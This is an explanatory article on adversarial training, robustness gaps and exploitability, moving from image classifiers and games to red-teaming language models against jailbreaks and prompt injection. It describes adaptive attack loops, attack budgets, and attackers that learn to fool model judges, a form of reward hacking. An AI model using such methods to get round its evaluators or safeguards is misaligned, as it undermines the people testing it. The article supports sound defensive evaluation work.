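# Do adversarially trained models overfit to the strength of their red teams?

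## Adversarial training and what overfitting to a red team would mean

In adversarial training, developers attack a machine-learning model during training and teach it to respond correctly, to help it resist deliberate attempts to make it fail. The model is called the defender. An attacker, or adversary, can be a person, a search program or another model. The attackers that developers use to train or test a defender are its red team.

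Adversarial training grew out of image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier misidentify the object in a picture. Developers have since applied it to robots, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its production models against an automated attacker.

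A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and much worse on new ones. In ordinary training, the examples are sampled from the world, but in adversarial training an attacker creates them, so the model can also overfit to the attacker. It may learn how this particular attacker behaves at this level of effort and remain vulnerable to one that is more patient or behaves differently.

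### A problem with two levels

The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The inner part, W, is the worst loss the attacker can cause on a single input. Here x is the input, such as a photograph, y is the right answer, and θ is the defender's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the defender's answer is. In the inner problem, the attacker adds to x the change δ that raises the loss most, chosen from a set S of permitted changes. For images, S might let every pixel shift by a small fixed amount. In the outer problem, the developers look for parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged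 over the data 𝒟, as small as possible. In practice, the attacker alters a batch of inputs, the developers update the defender on the altered inputs paired with the right answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the inner maximum is close to zero for every input, no permitted change fools the defender, however an attacker searches for one. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the changes in S and depends on having the true maximum.

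Usually, nobody can compute the true maximum. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) points out that finding the highest one is NP-hard in most practical settings, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. An actual attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and if it fails, another attack may still work. The search is harder for text than for images because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount and the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with length.

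So developers put an available attacker A in place of the maximum and train on whatever it finds:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,\, x+A(\theta,x,y),\, y)\right]$$

This substitution makes it possible to overfit to a red team. Mądry and colleagues saw a clear case with two attacks on images. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to it because it produced such a restricted set of examples, and they showed no resistance to PGD.

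Multi-step attackers fall short of the maximum too. Practitioners generally stop the search early, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), and a poor solution to the attacker's problem can push the defender's update in a misleading direction. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the attacker's solution only when that solution is exact. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that the method still works well in practice despite this limitation, at least against the type of change the defender trained on.

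### Attackers that learn, and attacks on language models

Many attackers and defenders act over a series of steps and are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it can expect. An attacker can learn this way if it is rewarded when the defender fails. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent's opponents are copies or past versions of itself. Language-model researchers also use the term for an attacker and a defender that train alongside each other.

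Research on language models often discusses two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. A prompt injection overrides the instructions the model should follow. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if a third party plants it in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. An indirect injection often harms the user.

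### Strength, breadth and adaptivity

People often speak of a "strong" red team when they mean one of three different things.

Attack strength is how much search, computing power, skill or access an attacker has, with the type of attack held fixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measure it as computation. They find that running the same attack for more rounds smoothly raises its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. Access also matters because an attacker who can read the model's parameters can calculate which changes to the input will help the attack, while one who sees only the model's replies has to use trial and error.

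Strengthening a red team's attacks does not increase their breadth, which is the number of attack types they cover. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this on models that grade or rank texts. More intense training against word swaps and similar small edits did not reliably help against content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra material into the text, and in some combinations it made the models more vulnerable to injection. Training on injection helped most clearly against injection, but it typically helped less against the small edits.

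An attack is adaptive if somebody designs or trains it against the finished defender, either knowing its defences or being free to query it. A fixed list of old attacks is not adaptive, however long it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported success rates near zero for the majority. The new attacks also used much more computation than many of the old ones, so their higher success rates may not be due to adaptivity alone.

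Red teams can be broad or narrow, and static or adaptive, in any combination. A collection of ten thousand jailbreaks from the internet may be broad but is static. PGD on images is narrow, but it recomputes its attack against the current model at every round of training.

### The robustness gap

Take a defender whose training is over, and measure two attack success rates on the same fresh test cases: one for the attacker it trained against and one for a new attacker. Call the second minus the first the robustness gap. The success rate here is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets through at least once within its budget. (The game-theoretic relative of this quantity, exploitability, concerns the best possible opponent.)

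The closest formal treatment is by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They write S for the "source" attacker used in training, T for the "target" attacker that turns up later, and split the difference in the defender's loss into two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)\big]$$

The hat marks loss on the training data; the other terms are expected losses on fresh data. The first bracket is the extra loss from facing a different attacker. The second is ordinary overfitting, in which the attacker stays the same and only the inputs are new. Ordinary overfitting can be severe under adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that training to the end, instead of stopping at the best point, raised error under attack by 8.2 percentage points on the image dataset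 CIFAR-10 and by 22.8 on ImageNet. Measuring both attackers on fresh test cases keeps this separate problem out of the robustness gap.

An invented example shows how to read the numbers. A company trains an email assistant to resist prompt injections from one attacker, which uses one type of attack and can make up to 100 queries per test case. The company then freezes the assistant and tests it against four attackers. The four columns show possible results of the test.

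| Attacker (invented success rates) | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacker, 100 queries | 5% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Same attacker, 1,000 queries | 65% | 9% | 8% | 52% |
| New type of attack, 100 queries | 8% | 60% | 7% | 47% |
| Attacker trained after the freeze | 70% | 66% | 12% | 58% |

Outcome A shows overfitting to strength. The assistant resists an unfamiliar type of attack but fails when the familiar attacker searches ten times as long, a gap of 60 points. Outcome B shows overfitting to type, because the extra search makes little difference but the new type of attack opens a gap of 55 points. Outcomes C and D show neither kind of overfitting, and the gaps in both are modest. In D, however, the assistant never learned to resist even its own training attacker, so a small gap is a good sign only when the attack success rates are low to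 begin with.

The attacker trained after the freeze does about equally well in A and B. It can find the weakness, but the company cannot tell from that attacker's success rate alone whether to buy more search or more variety. If that attacker succeeded 66% of the time while the other three stayed below 10%, the company would have a real weakness that its controlled tests had missed.

We should expect some gap in any case, because an attacker with more options can always do at least as well as one with fewer, provided it uses them properly, and repeated tries add up. Suppose every 100 queries gave the training attacker an independent 5% chance of success on each test case. Ten rounds would then succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases from repetition alone. The 65% in outcome A is well above that, but a better check is to train a second assistant against the 1,000-query attacker. If that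 attacker then succeeds against the second assistant only 10% of the time, the first assistant failed because its red team was too weak. If the second assistant does no better than the first, the problem is in the model or the task.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on spam filters for text messages and found a milder form of outcome B. One filter trained on a limited class of disguised messages, the other on the full range. Against five unfamiliar attacks from the limited class, the narrow filter trailed by at most 2.3 points and was slightly ahead on two. It trailed by 4.0 points on reordered text and by 19.8 on homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes.

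### Two expectations

Adversarial training may teach defenders to resist the attacks they saw and little more, because the practical formula doesn't reward resistance to an attack that A never produces. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker supplies a side wind. If the wind at a given spot always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may topple when the wind drops or turns. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe the same problem in game-playing agents, where earlier defences stopped one specific attacker but remained vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues add that partial success counts for less in security than elsewhere, because an attacker looks for the cases that the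 defender cannot handle. A translation program, by contrast, is useful if it handles most unfamiliar sentences.

The other expectation is that training against strong and varied attackers produces general resistance. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached peaks of nearly equal loss. They inferred that no attacker relying on gradients (the local slope of the loss) would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attackers. Their network for handwritten digits partly supports this. It classified 93.2% of images correctly under a 40-step attack and 89.3% when the attacker had fifty times as many steps, but its accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could change pixels by somewhat more than training had allowed. NIST states without qualification that stronger attacks in training make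 a model more resilient.

Some theory supports the hope that resistance also carries over to new types of attack. Dai and colleagues proved an upper bound on the extra loss from an unforeseen attacker. The bound depends on how far that attacker can shift the defender's internal features. Training can stabilise those features only against the attacks it includes, so the argument also assumes that features which barely shift under known attacks will not shift far under unknown ones. Training against varied attackers may help to make that assumption true. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that the earlier defences failed because their attackers were too alike. In experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, robots trained against three attackers generally withstood attackers from other training runs, while robots trained against a single attacker did not.

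If the first expectation is right, each new type of attacker should reopen a large robustness gap, however hard the red team has pushed on the types it knows. If the second is right, the gap should shrink as the red team gains strength and breadth, even for adaptive attacks. Much may depend on whether anyone can specify the set S. For images, a limit on pixel changes defines it crudely. For language models, Schwinn and colleagues note that evaluations often place no constraint on the attacker's text.

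## How exploitability is measured

The size of a robustness gap depends on which new attacker the tester tries. Exploitability, a measure from game theory, removes that dependence because it is defined against the best possible opponent. Usually nobody can find that opponent, so testers train the best attacker they can and treat its success as a lower bound on exploitability.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

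In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player might face, and it may involve choosing at random. Write u(d, a) for the defender's average payoff when the defender plays strategy d and the attacker plays a. The attacker then receives −u(d, a). A best response to d is any attacker strategy that leaves the defender with the least:

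$$b(d)\in\arg\min_{a}\;u(d,a)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (d\*, a\*) that neither player can improve on by changing alone:

$$u(d,a^*)\;\le\;u(d^*,a^*)\;\le\;u(d^*,a)\qquad\text{for every } d \text{ and } a$$

Every finite zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the defender the same payoff v\*, the value of the game. The defender's exploitability is how far a best response can push it below that value:

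$$e(d)=v^*-\min_{a}\,u(d,a)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, v\* is zero. If the defender plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an attacker who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the defender's exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability is 1, the maximum, for a defender that always plays rock, and 0 for one that picks each move with equal probability.

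An excellent player is not necessarily a good attacker. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found a similar result in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). A program playing very close to equilibrium won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak opponent.

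Many game programs have to play both seats, so researchers usually average over them. With u now standing for player 1's payoff, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big]$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the program's strategies in the two seats. The value of the game cancels out, so the tester needs two best responses and doesn't have to solve the game. Units vary between papers. Some report NashConv, which is the same quantity without the half. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, a set of fighting games for testing agents, report the attacker's win rate, on which an unexploitable agent would score about 50% and not zero.

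### Why large games rule out the exact value

To compute an exact best response, the tester holds the defender's strategy fixed and works backwards from every way the game can end, picking the action with the best expected result at each of the attacker's decisions. If the defender has hidden cards, the calculation averages over what they might be. The tester has to go through the whole tree of possible games.

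Computers can now calculate exact exploitability for larger games than before. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code to do this for five games, including versions of noughts and crosses and Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves. The largest has about 29 billion states, and the calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. But Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual compromise, reporting exact exploitability for the mid-sized games and results of matches against other programs for no-limit hold'em and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu.

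Exact exploitability would not be very informative for chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. The two programs differ in how hard it is to find a line that beats them.

### Freezing the defender and training an attacker

Once the defender's strategy is fixed, the defender is part of the attacker's environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. Timbers and colleagues built their test on this fact, and most later tests follow the same steps.

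The tester starts by freezing the defender, including any settings that affect how it acts. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) shows how much one setting can matter for an agent that plays competitive Pokémon battles. On a scale from −1 to 1, an opponent that knew the agent's strategy gained an average of 0.0004 when the agent chose its moves at random using the probabilities it had computed, and 0.117 when the agent always played its most probable move. Both figures come from a simplified model of the game, so they don't bound losses from anything the model leaves out.

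Next, the tester decides what information the attacker can access and how much computing power it can use, then trains it. Timbers and colleagues let their attacker consult the defender's strategy while searching ahead. To train it against chess and Go programs, they used 64 of Google's TPU chips for playing and 4 for learning, over one day. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) let attackers query the frozen Go program on any position but not see its parameters.

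Finally, the trained attacker plays new games, and the tester reports its success together with the budget. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) repeats the training with three learning methods, each given 50,000 practice runs, and reports the best result. A tester who trains several attackers should pick the best one on one set of games and score it on another, or luck will inflate the result.

Whatever attacker â comes out of this, it can do no better than a best response:

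$$v^*-u(d,\hat a)\;\le\;v^*-\min_a u(d,a)\;=\;e(d)$$

Sampling error aside, the measured gain is a lower bound on exploitability, and an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak.

Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound was on small games where the exact exploitability is known. Their neural-network attacks recovered between 86% and 97% of it, but far more slowly than the exact calculation, which took 30 millionths of a second in Leduc poker compared with 150 seconds for the learned attack. On a larger simplified poker game, they compared the learned attack with local best response, an older attack that looks a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written rule for judging poker positions. Against an opponent that always calls, the learned attack found 69% of the exploitability and local best response found 99%. Against an opponent that plays at random, the learned attack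 found 99% and local best response found 65%. Both opponents play very badly, yet either attack used alone would have missed about a third of the exploitability of one of them.

The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues is the best example of why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attacker learned to beat a copy of the chess program saved early in training, but no later copy. They think it failed against the later copies because it never won, which left it nothing to learn from. Yet the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so stronger opponents were readily available.

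The same doubt applies to more encouraging results. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers trained against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of it and about 0.25 from later ones. The agent may have become much harder to exploit, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for this type of attacker to find. Running the same attacker on a defender with a known flaw that is about as hard to find can help distinguish these explanations. If the attacker misses that flaw, its failure to find flaws in other defenders is very weak evidence that they have none.

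### Ratings, old opponents and fixed pools

Training new attackers is expensive, so researchers often use cheaper measures. The most familiar is the Elo rating from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A single rating per player predicts results reliably only if skill is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, which wrongly predicts even odds for every pairing. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) found a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An agent's rating also depends on who enters the tournament, and it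 rises if somebody adds many copies of an opponent the agent beats.

Li and colleagues measured both Elo and exploitability for agents playing *Street Fighter*. Among agents playing on the right-hand side of the screen, the best league-trained agent had an Elo rating of 1503, and an agent trained with a simpler method had 919. Newly trained attackers beat the league-trained agent 94% of the time and the other agent 90% of the time. That small difference could easily be noise, but the league-trained agent was not measurably harder for a dedicated attacker to beat, despite its lead of nearly 600 rating points.

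A high win rate against past versions can also hide exploitability. Suppose an agent learns by beating its latest predecessor and moves from always playing rock to always paper, then always scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every round, but all of them are maximally exploitable. Testing against the whole history would expose this cycle, but it would miss a weakness that all the versions share. Timbers and colleagues suspect such a weakness in the Go program they attacked. Their attacker steered the program to nearly full boards where passing lost the game. The program had probably encountered this situation only at the very start of self-play and then forgotten it.

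Worst-case win rate over a fixed pool is a better measure, because a good average cannot hide a disastrous match. In a test by Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a rebuilt version of the *StarCraft* agent AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games overall but 1% against its worst opponent. The pool is still the limit. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) writes the problem as a sum:

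$$\text{exploitability in the full game}=\text{exploitability within the pool}+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\ge 0$$

Here ε is the extra amount that best responses from outside the pool would gain. The first term can fall to zero while ε remains arbitrarily large, and the size of ε cannot be determined from the pool alone.

### Relative population performance

When no single agent is best, it can make more sense to compare whole groups. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat the choice of agent as a game of its own. Take a population 𝔓 of defenders and a population 𝔔 of attackers, and let A be the matrix of results, with one row per defender and one column per attacker. Let p and q be the equilibrium probabilities with which the two sides choose their agents. The relative population performance is

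$$v(\mathfrak P,\mathfrak Q)=p^{\top}A\,q=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,p_i\,q_j$$

Some random mixture of the defenders achieves at least v on average against any mixture of these attackers. In this invented example with two defenders, the entries are the defenders' win rates, so 50% is an even match.

| Defender's win rate | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 (trained later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
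| Defender 2 | 30% | 70% | 20% |

With only the first two attackers in play, the defenders' side wins 55% against either one if it picks each defender half the time. The attackers' side can hold it to that rate by choosing Attacker 1 with probability 3/8 and Attacker 2 with probability 5/8, because both defenders then win exactly 55%. So v is 0.55. Adding copies of any agent would not change v, which avoids one fault of Elo.

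The 55% applies only to the mixture, however. A company that deploys Defender 1 alone can count on only 40%, and one that deploys Defender 2 alone can count on 30%. If Attacker 3 is added, the defenders' best strategy is to play Defender 2 every time, and v drops to 0.20. The score drops even though the defenders have not changed, because the earlier score covered only the attackers that had been trained. Balduzzi and colleagues note that any agent that seems beaten may belong to a cycle that the pool only partly contains, so a finite pool supports no strong conclusion about the full game.

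### Replayed attacks and adaptive tests

Tests of language models often use another kind of fixed pool, a file of old attacks. The tester sends each attack to the defender and counts how many work. Such a static test is easy to run, repeatable, and the same for every model. It is a sensible way to check that an update has not made a model vulnerable to old attacks again.

A fixed set of saved attacks is a weak measure of exploitability because the attacks were chosen for their success against an earlier model. The model being tested may have trained on them or on similar ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, warns that hand-written attacks cover so narrow a range that a model trained on them may fail against unseen attacks even in the same scenario.

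Most adaptive attacks follow a loop that Nasr and colleagues describe: the attacker proposes candidates, scores the defender's responses, selects the most promising candidates, and uses them to update the next proposals. A gradient method, a reinforcement learner, an evolutionary search or a person can run this loop. Nasr and colleagues also criticise the practice of running a standard search attack on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. Such an attack responds to the defender, but the researchers running it haven't considered where that particular defence is likely to fail.

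Adaptive tests make defenders harder to compare. If testers design a separate attack for each defender, the difference between a 60% success rate on one and 80% on another may reflect the testers' skill, and Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking defences by their results. A static set of attacks can rank defenders on known attacks but can't bound what an attacker could achieve. It makes sense to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

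### Success against compute

Every trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a single success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose attackers eventually beat two defenders 90% of the time, but need one hour on a single processor to reach that rate against the first and ten thousand hours against the second. A curve of attacker success against attacker compute shows this difference. It also shows whether success was still rising when the compute budget ran out, in which case the reported rate mostly reflects the size of that budget.

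A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the defender may have no more weaknesses that the attacker can find, or the attacker may be stuck. Tseng and colleagues concluded that several of their Go attackers had got stuck, because a later attacker, trained for longer, beat the same defenders. A flat curve is stronger evidence that the defender has no such weaknesses left if several training runs from different starting points all flatten out.

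Exploitability also depends on how much the defender searches before each move. Timbers and colleagues found that their attacker needed much longer to find a winning method against a Go program that searched more. Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways: whether an attacker can draw the defender into game-losing blunders that a human would not make, how much compute it takes to train a winning attacker, and how well the defender can overcome a weakness by searching more during play.

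Dividing the attacker's training compute by the defender's gives a ratio that can be compared across small and large systems. Raw compute is harder to compare, because a thousand processor-hours is a lot for attacking a toy program but very little next to the compute used to train a leading model. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 81% of games against a hardened Go program after using less than 5% of the program's training compute. If the ratio rises as developers put more compute into defence, the compute needed for a successful attack is growing faster than the defender's. Testers need to say whether they count all of the defender's training or only its adversarial training, since the total may be far larger. They also need to say whether the attacker's compute includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from.

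Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample compute because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim of security, but a developer choosing between two imperfect defenders still needs to know how exploitability changes with the attacker's compute.

### Carrying the method over to language models

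For a language model, the part of the best response belongs to the attacker that would achieve the highest success rate against this exact model, with its filters and instructions in place, under stated rules of access. The rate over n test cases with k attempts at each is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le i\le k}\,J(x_j,\,y_{ij})$$

where x_j is a test case, y_ij is the defender's response to the i-th attempt at it, and J is 1 if the judge counts that response as a successful attack and 0 if not. The game is no longer purely zero-sum, because the defender also has to be useful. A model that refuses every request would hold the rate at zero and be worthless, so the figure needs a score on ordinary tasks beside it.

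Measured exploitability depends on the attacker's access to the model and the number of queries allowed. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can read the model's parameters, those who see only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only its final text. They note that one well-known gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 in all, to tune a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). A test capped at a hundred queries excludes that attack. An attacker might also practise thousands of times on a private copy of the model and then need only one attempt on the real one. A report that counts only attempts on the real model understates the effort behind such an attack.

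Evaluators can't calculate an attack's success rate over many attempts from its success rate on one, so they have to test repeated attempts. Suppose two defenders each fail on 1% of single attempts. The first has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any test case, so a hundred attempts per case will succeed on about 63% of cases. The second always fails on the same 1% of cases and never on the others, so a hundred attempts per case will still succeed on only 1%.

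Errors by the judge can make the measured success rate too high to serve as a lower bound on exploitability. In most games the rules settle who won, but in language-model tests the judge is often another model, and an attacker rewarded by the judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender. Random errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, a hundred attempts per case would produce a reported success rate of about 87% against a defender that never failed. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason. Scoring can also affect the result in games. The attacker that beat the Go program of Timbers and colleagues won under the scoring rule most computer versions use, but human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the defender.

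## Why beating every known opponent does not protect against the next one

A game is non-transitive if results can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Most games mix transitive and cyclic results. Balduzzi and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that a symmetric zero-sum game between trainable agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and its margin over another agent is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others.

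Plain self-play, in which each version of an agent trains to beat the last one, relies on the game being transitive, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The disc game, an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, has no transitive part. Each agent is a point in a disc and beats the agents that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The best response to an agent on the rim is the point a quarter-turn clockwise, so self-play returns to the starting agent after four best responses, cycling as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

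The obvious remedy is to keep training against old opponents. Fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) all do this, but they weight those opponents differently.

### What the algorithms compute

Fictitious play starts from a complete table of payoffs A, with one row for each of the defender's strategies and one column for each of the attacker's. In every round, each player looks at how often the other has used each strategy so far and plays the best response to that record:

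$$i_t\in\arg\max_i\,(Ay_t)_i,\qquad j_t\in\arg\min_j\,(A^{\top}x_t)_j$$

Here x_t and y_t count the defender's and the attacker's past choices after t rounds, and i_t and j_t are their next choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies x_t/t and y_t/t converge to a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, though the moves themselves need not settle. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) analyse a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players cycle through the moves forever. Each run of one move lasts one round longer than the run before it, and the frequency of each move approaches one third.

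Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten strategies per player in which it shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues then proved that no fixed power of t works for all games. In one of their games, with 76 strategies per player, the distance shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate.

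Double oracle does without the complete table. It needs a few starting strategies for each player and an oracle, which is any method that finds a best response among all the strategies of the full game. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies collected so far.
2. Find each player's best response, from the full game, to the other player's part of that solution.
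3. Add these responses to the collection, or stop if neither player has a new one.

In a finite game, every round but the last adds at least one strategy, so the algorithm has to stop. When it does, neither player can do better by switching to another strategy in the full game, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO for games too large for an exact oracle. The developers supply a starting agent for each side, a reinforcement-learning algorithm and a rule for weighting the population. In each round, they draw opponents from the weighted population, train a new agent against them for many games and add it. They then estimate the missing payoffs by playing the agents against each other, and recompute the weights. DeepMind used a relative of this method for AlphaStar.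 With exact best responses, the choice of weights turns PSRO into each of the older methods:

| Method | Opponents for the new agent | Guarantee in finite two-player zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response, a simple form of self-play | The latest agent only | None if the game has cycles |
| Fictitious play | All earlier agents, equally often | Average play converges, perhaps very slowly |
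| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of the population | Reaches equilibrium, at worst after adding every strategy |

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose both players start double oracle with rock as their only strategy. A win is again worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Population | Solution of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper, which wins every time | 1 |
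| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, which wins every time | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | None gains anything | 0 |

In the middle row, a player who always chooses paper never loses to a known opponent, because paper beats rock and draws with itself. Exploitability is therefore zero when measured inside the population, but it is still at its maximum in the full game because scissors, which beats paper, isn't in the population yet. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle has to list every strategy here, since the only equilibrium uses all three.

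The last row protects only a player who can choose at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six language models on a two-player game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to half of a model's replies and scored on the other half earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomiser, the opponent gained at most about 14%.

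This kind of failure can happen without cycles. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which both players secretly pick a whole number below some limit. The larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. This game is transitive. But if the largest number in the population is 7, the best response is 8, then 9, and so on. Each new agent beats all its predecessors and loses to its successor by the widest possible margin. If the players build their numbers from 30 hidden binary choices, there are about a billion numbers, and the expected number of rounds double oracle needs grows in proportion to that total. This is a worst case, and Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games.

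### Exploitability can rise between rounds

In rock-paper-scissors, the second round was no better than the first. It can also be worse, as McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, showed with a game of three strategies. These payoffs to the row player reproduce their figures:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
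| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Starting from A, the best response is B, which wins 1. Once the population is A and B, the restricted solution is to always play B, which C beats by 2. Exploitability therefore doubles from 1 to 2. (McAleer and colleagues add up both players' losses, so their figures are 2 and 4.) It drops to zero only when C joins. McAleer and colleagues also built a version with nine strategies in which exploitability rises in every round except the last. In large games developers nearly always stop before the last round, so they may end up with a defender that is easier to exploit than the one they started with.

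The trouble comes partly from the weights. Double oracle chooses the mixture that does best against known opponents. McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle keeps the same population but chooses the mixture that does best against any opponent in the full game:

$$w_t=\max_{p\in\Delta(\Pi_t)}\;\min_{a}\;u(p,a)$$

Here Π_t is the defender's population in round t, Δ(Π_t) is the set of mixtures of its members, and a ranges over every attacker strategy. The population only grows, so every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. The maximum therefore can't fall, and exploitability, which is v\* − w_t, can't rise.

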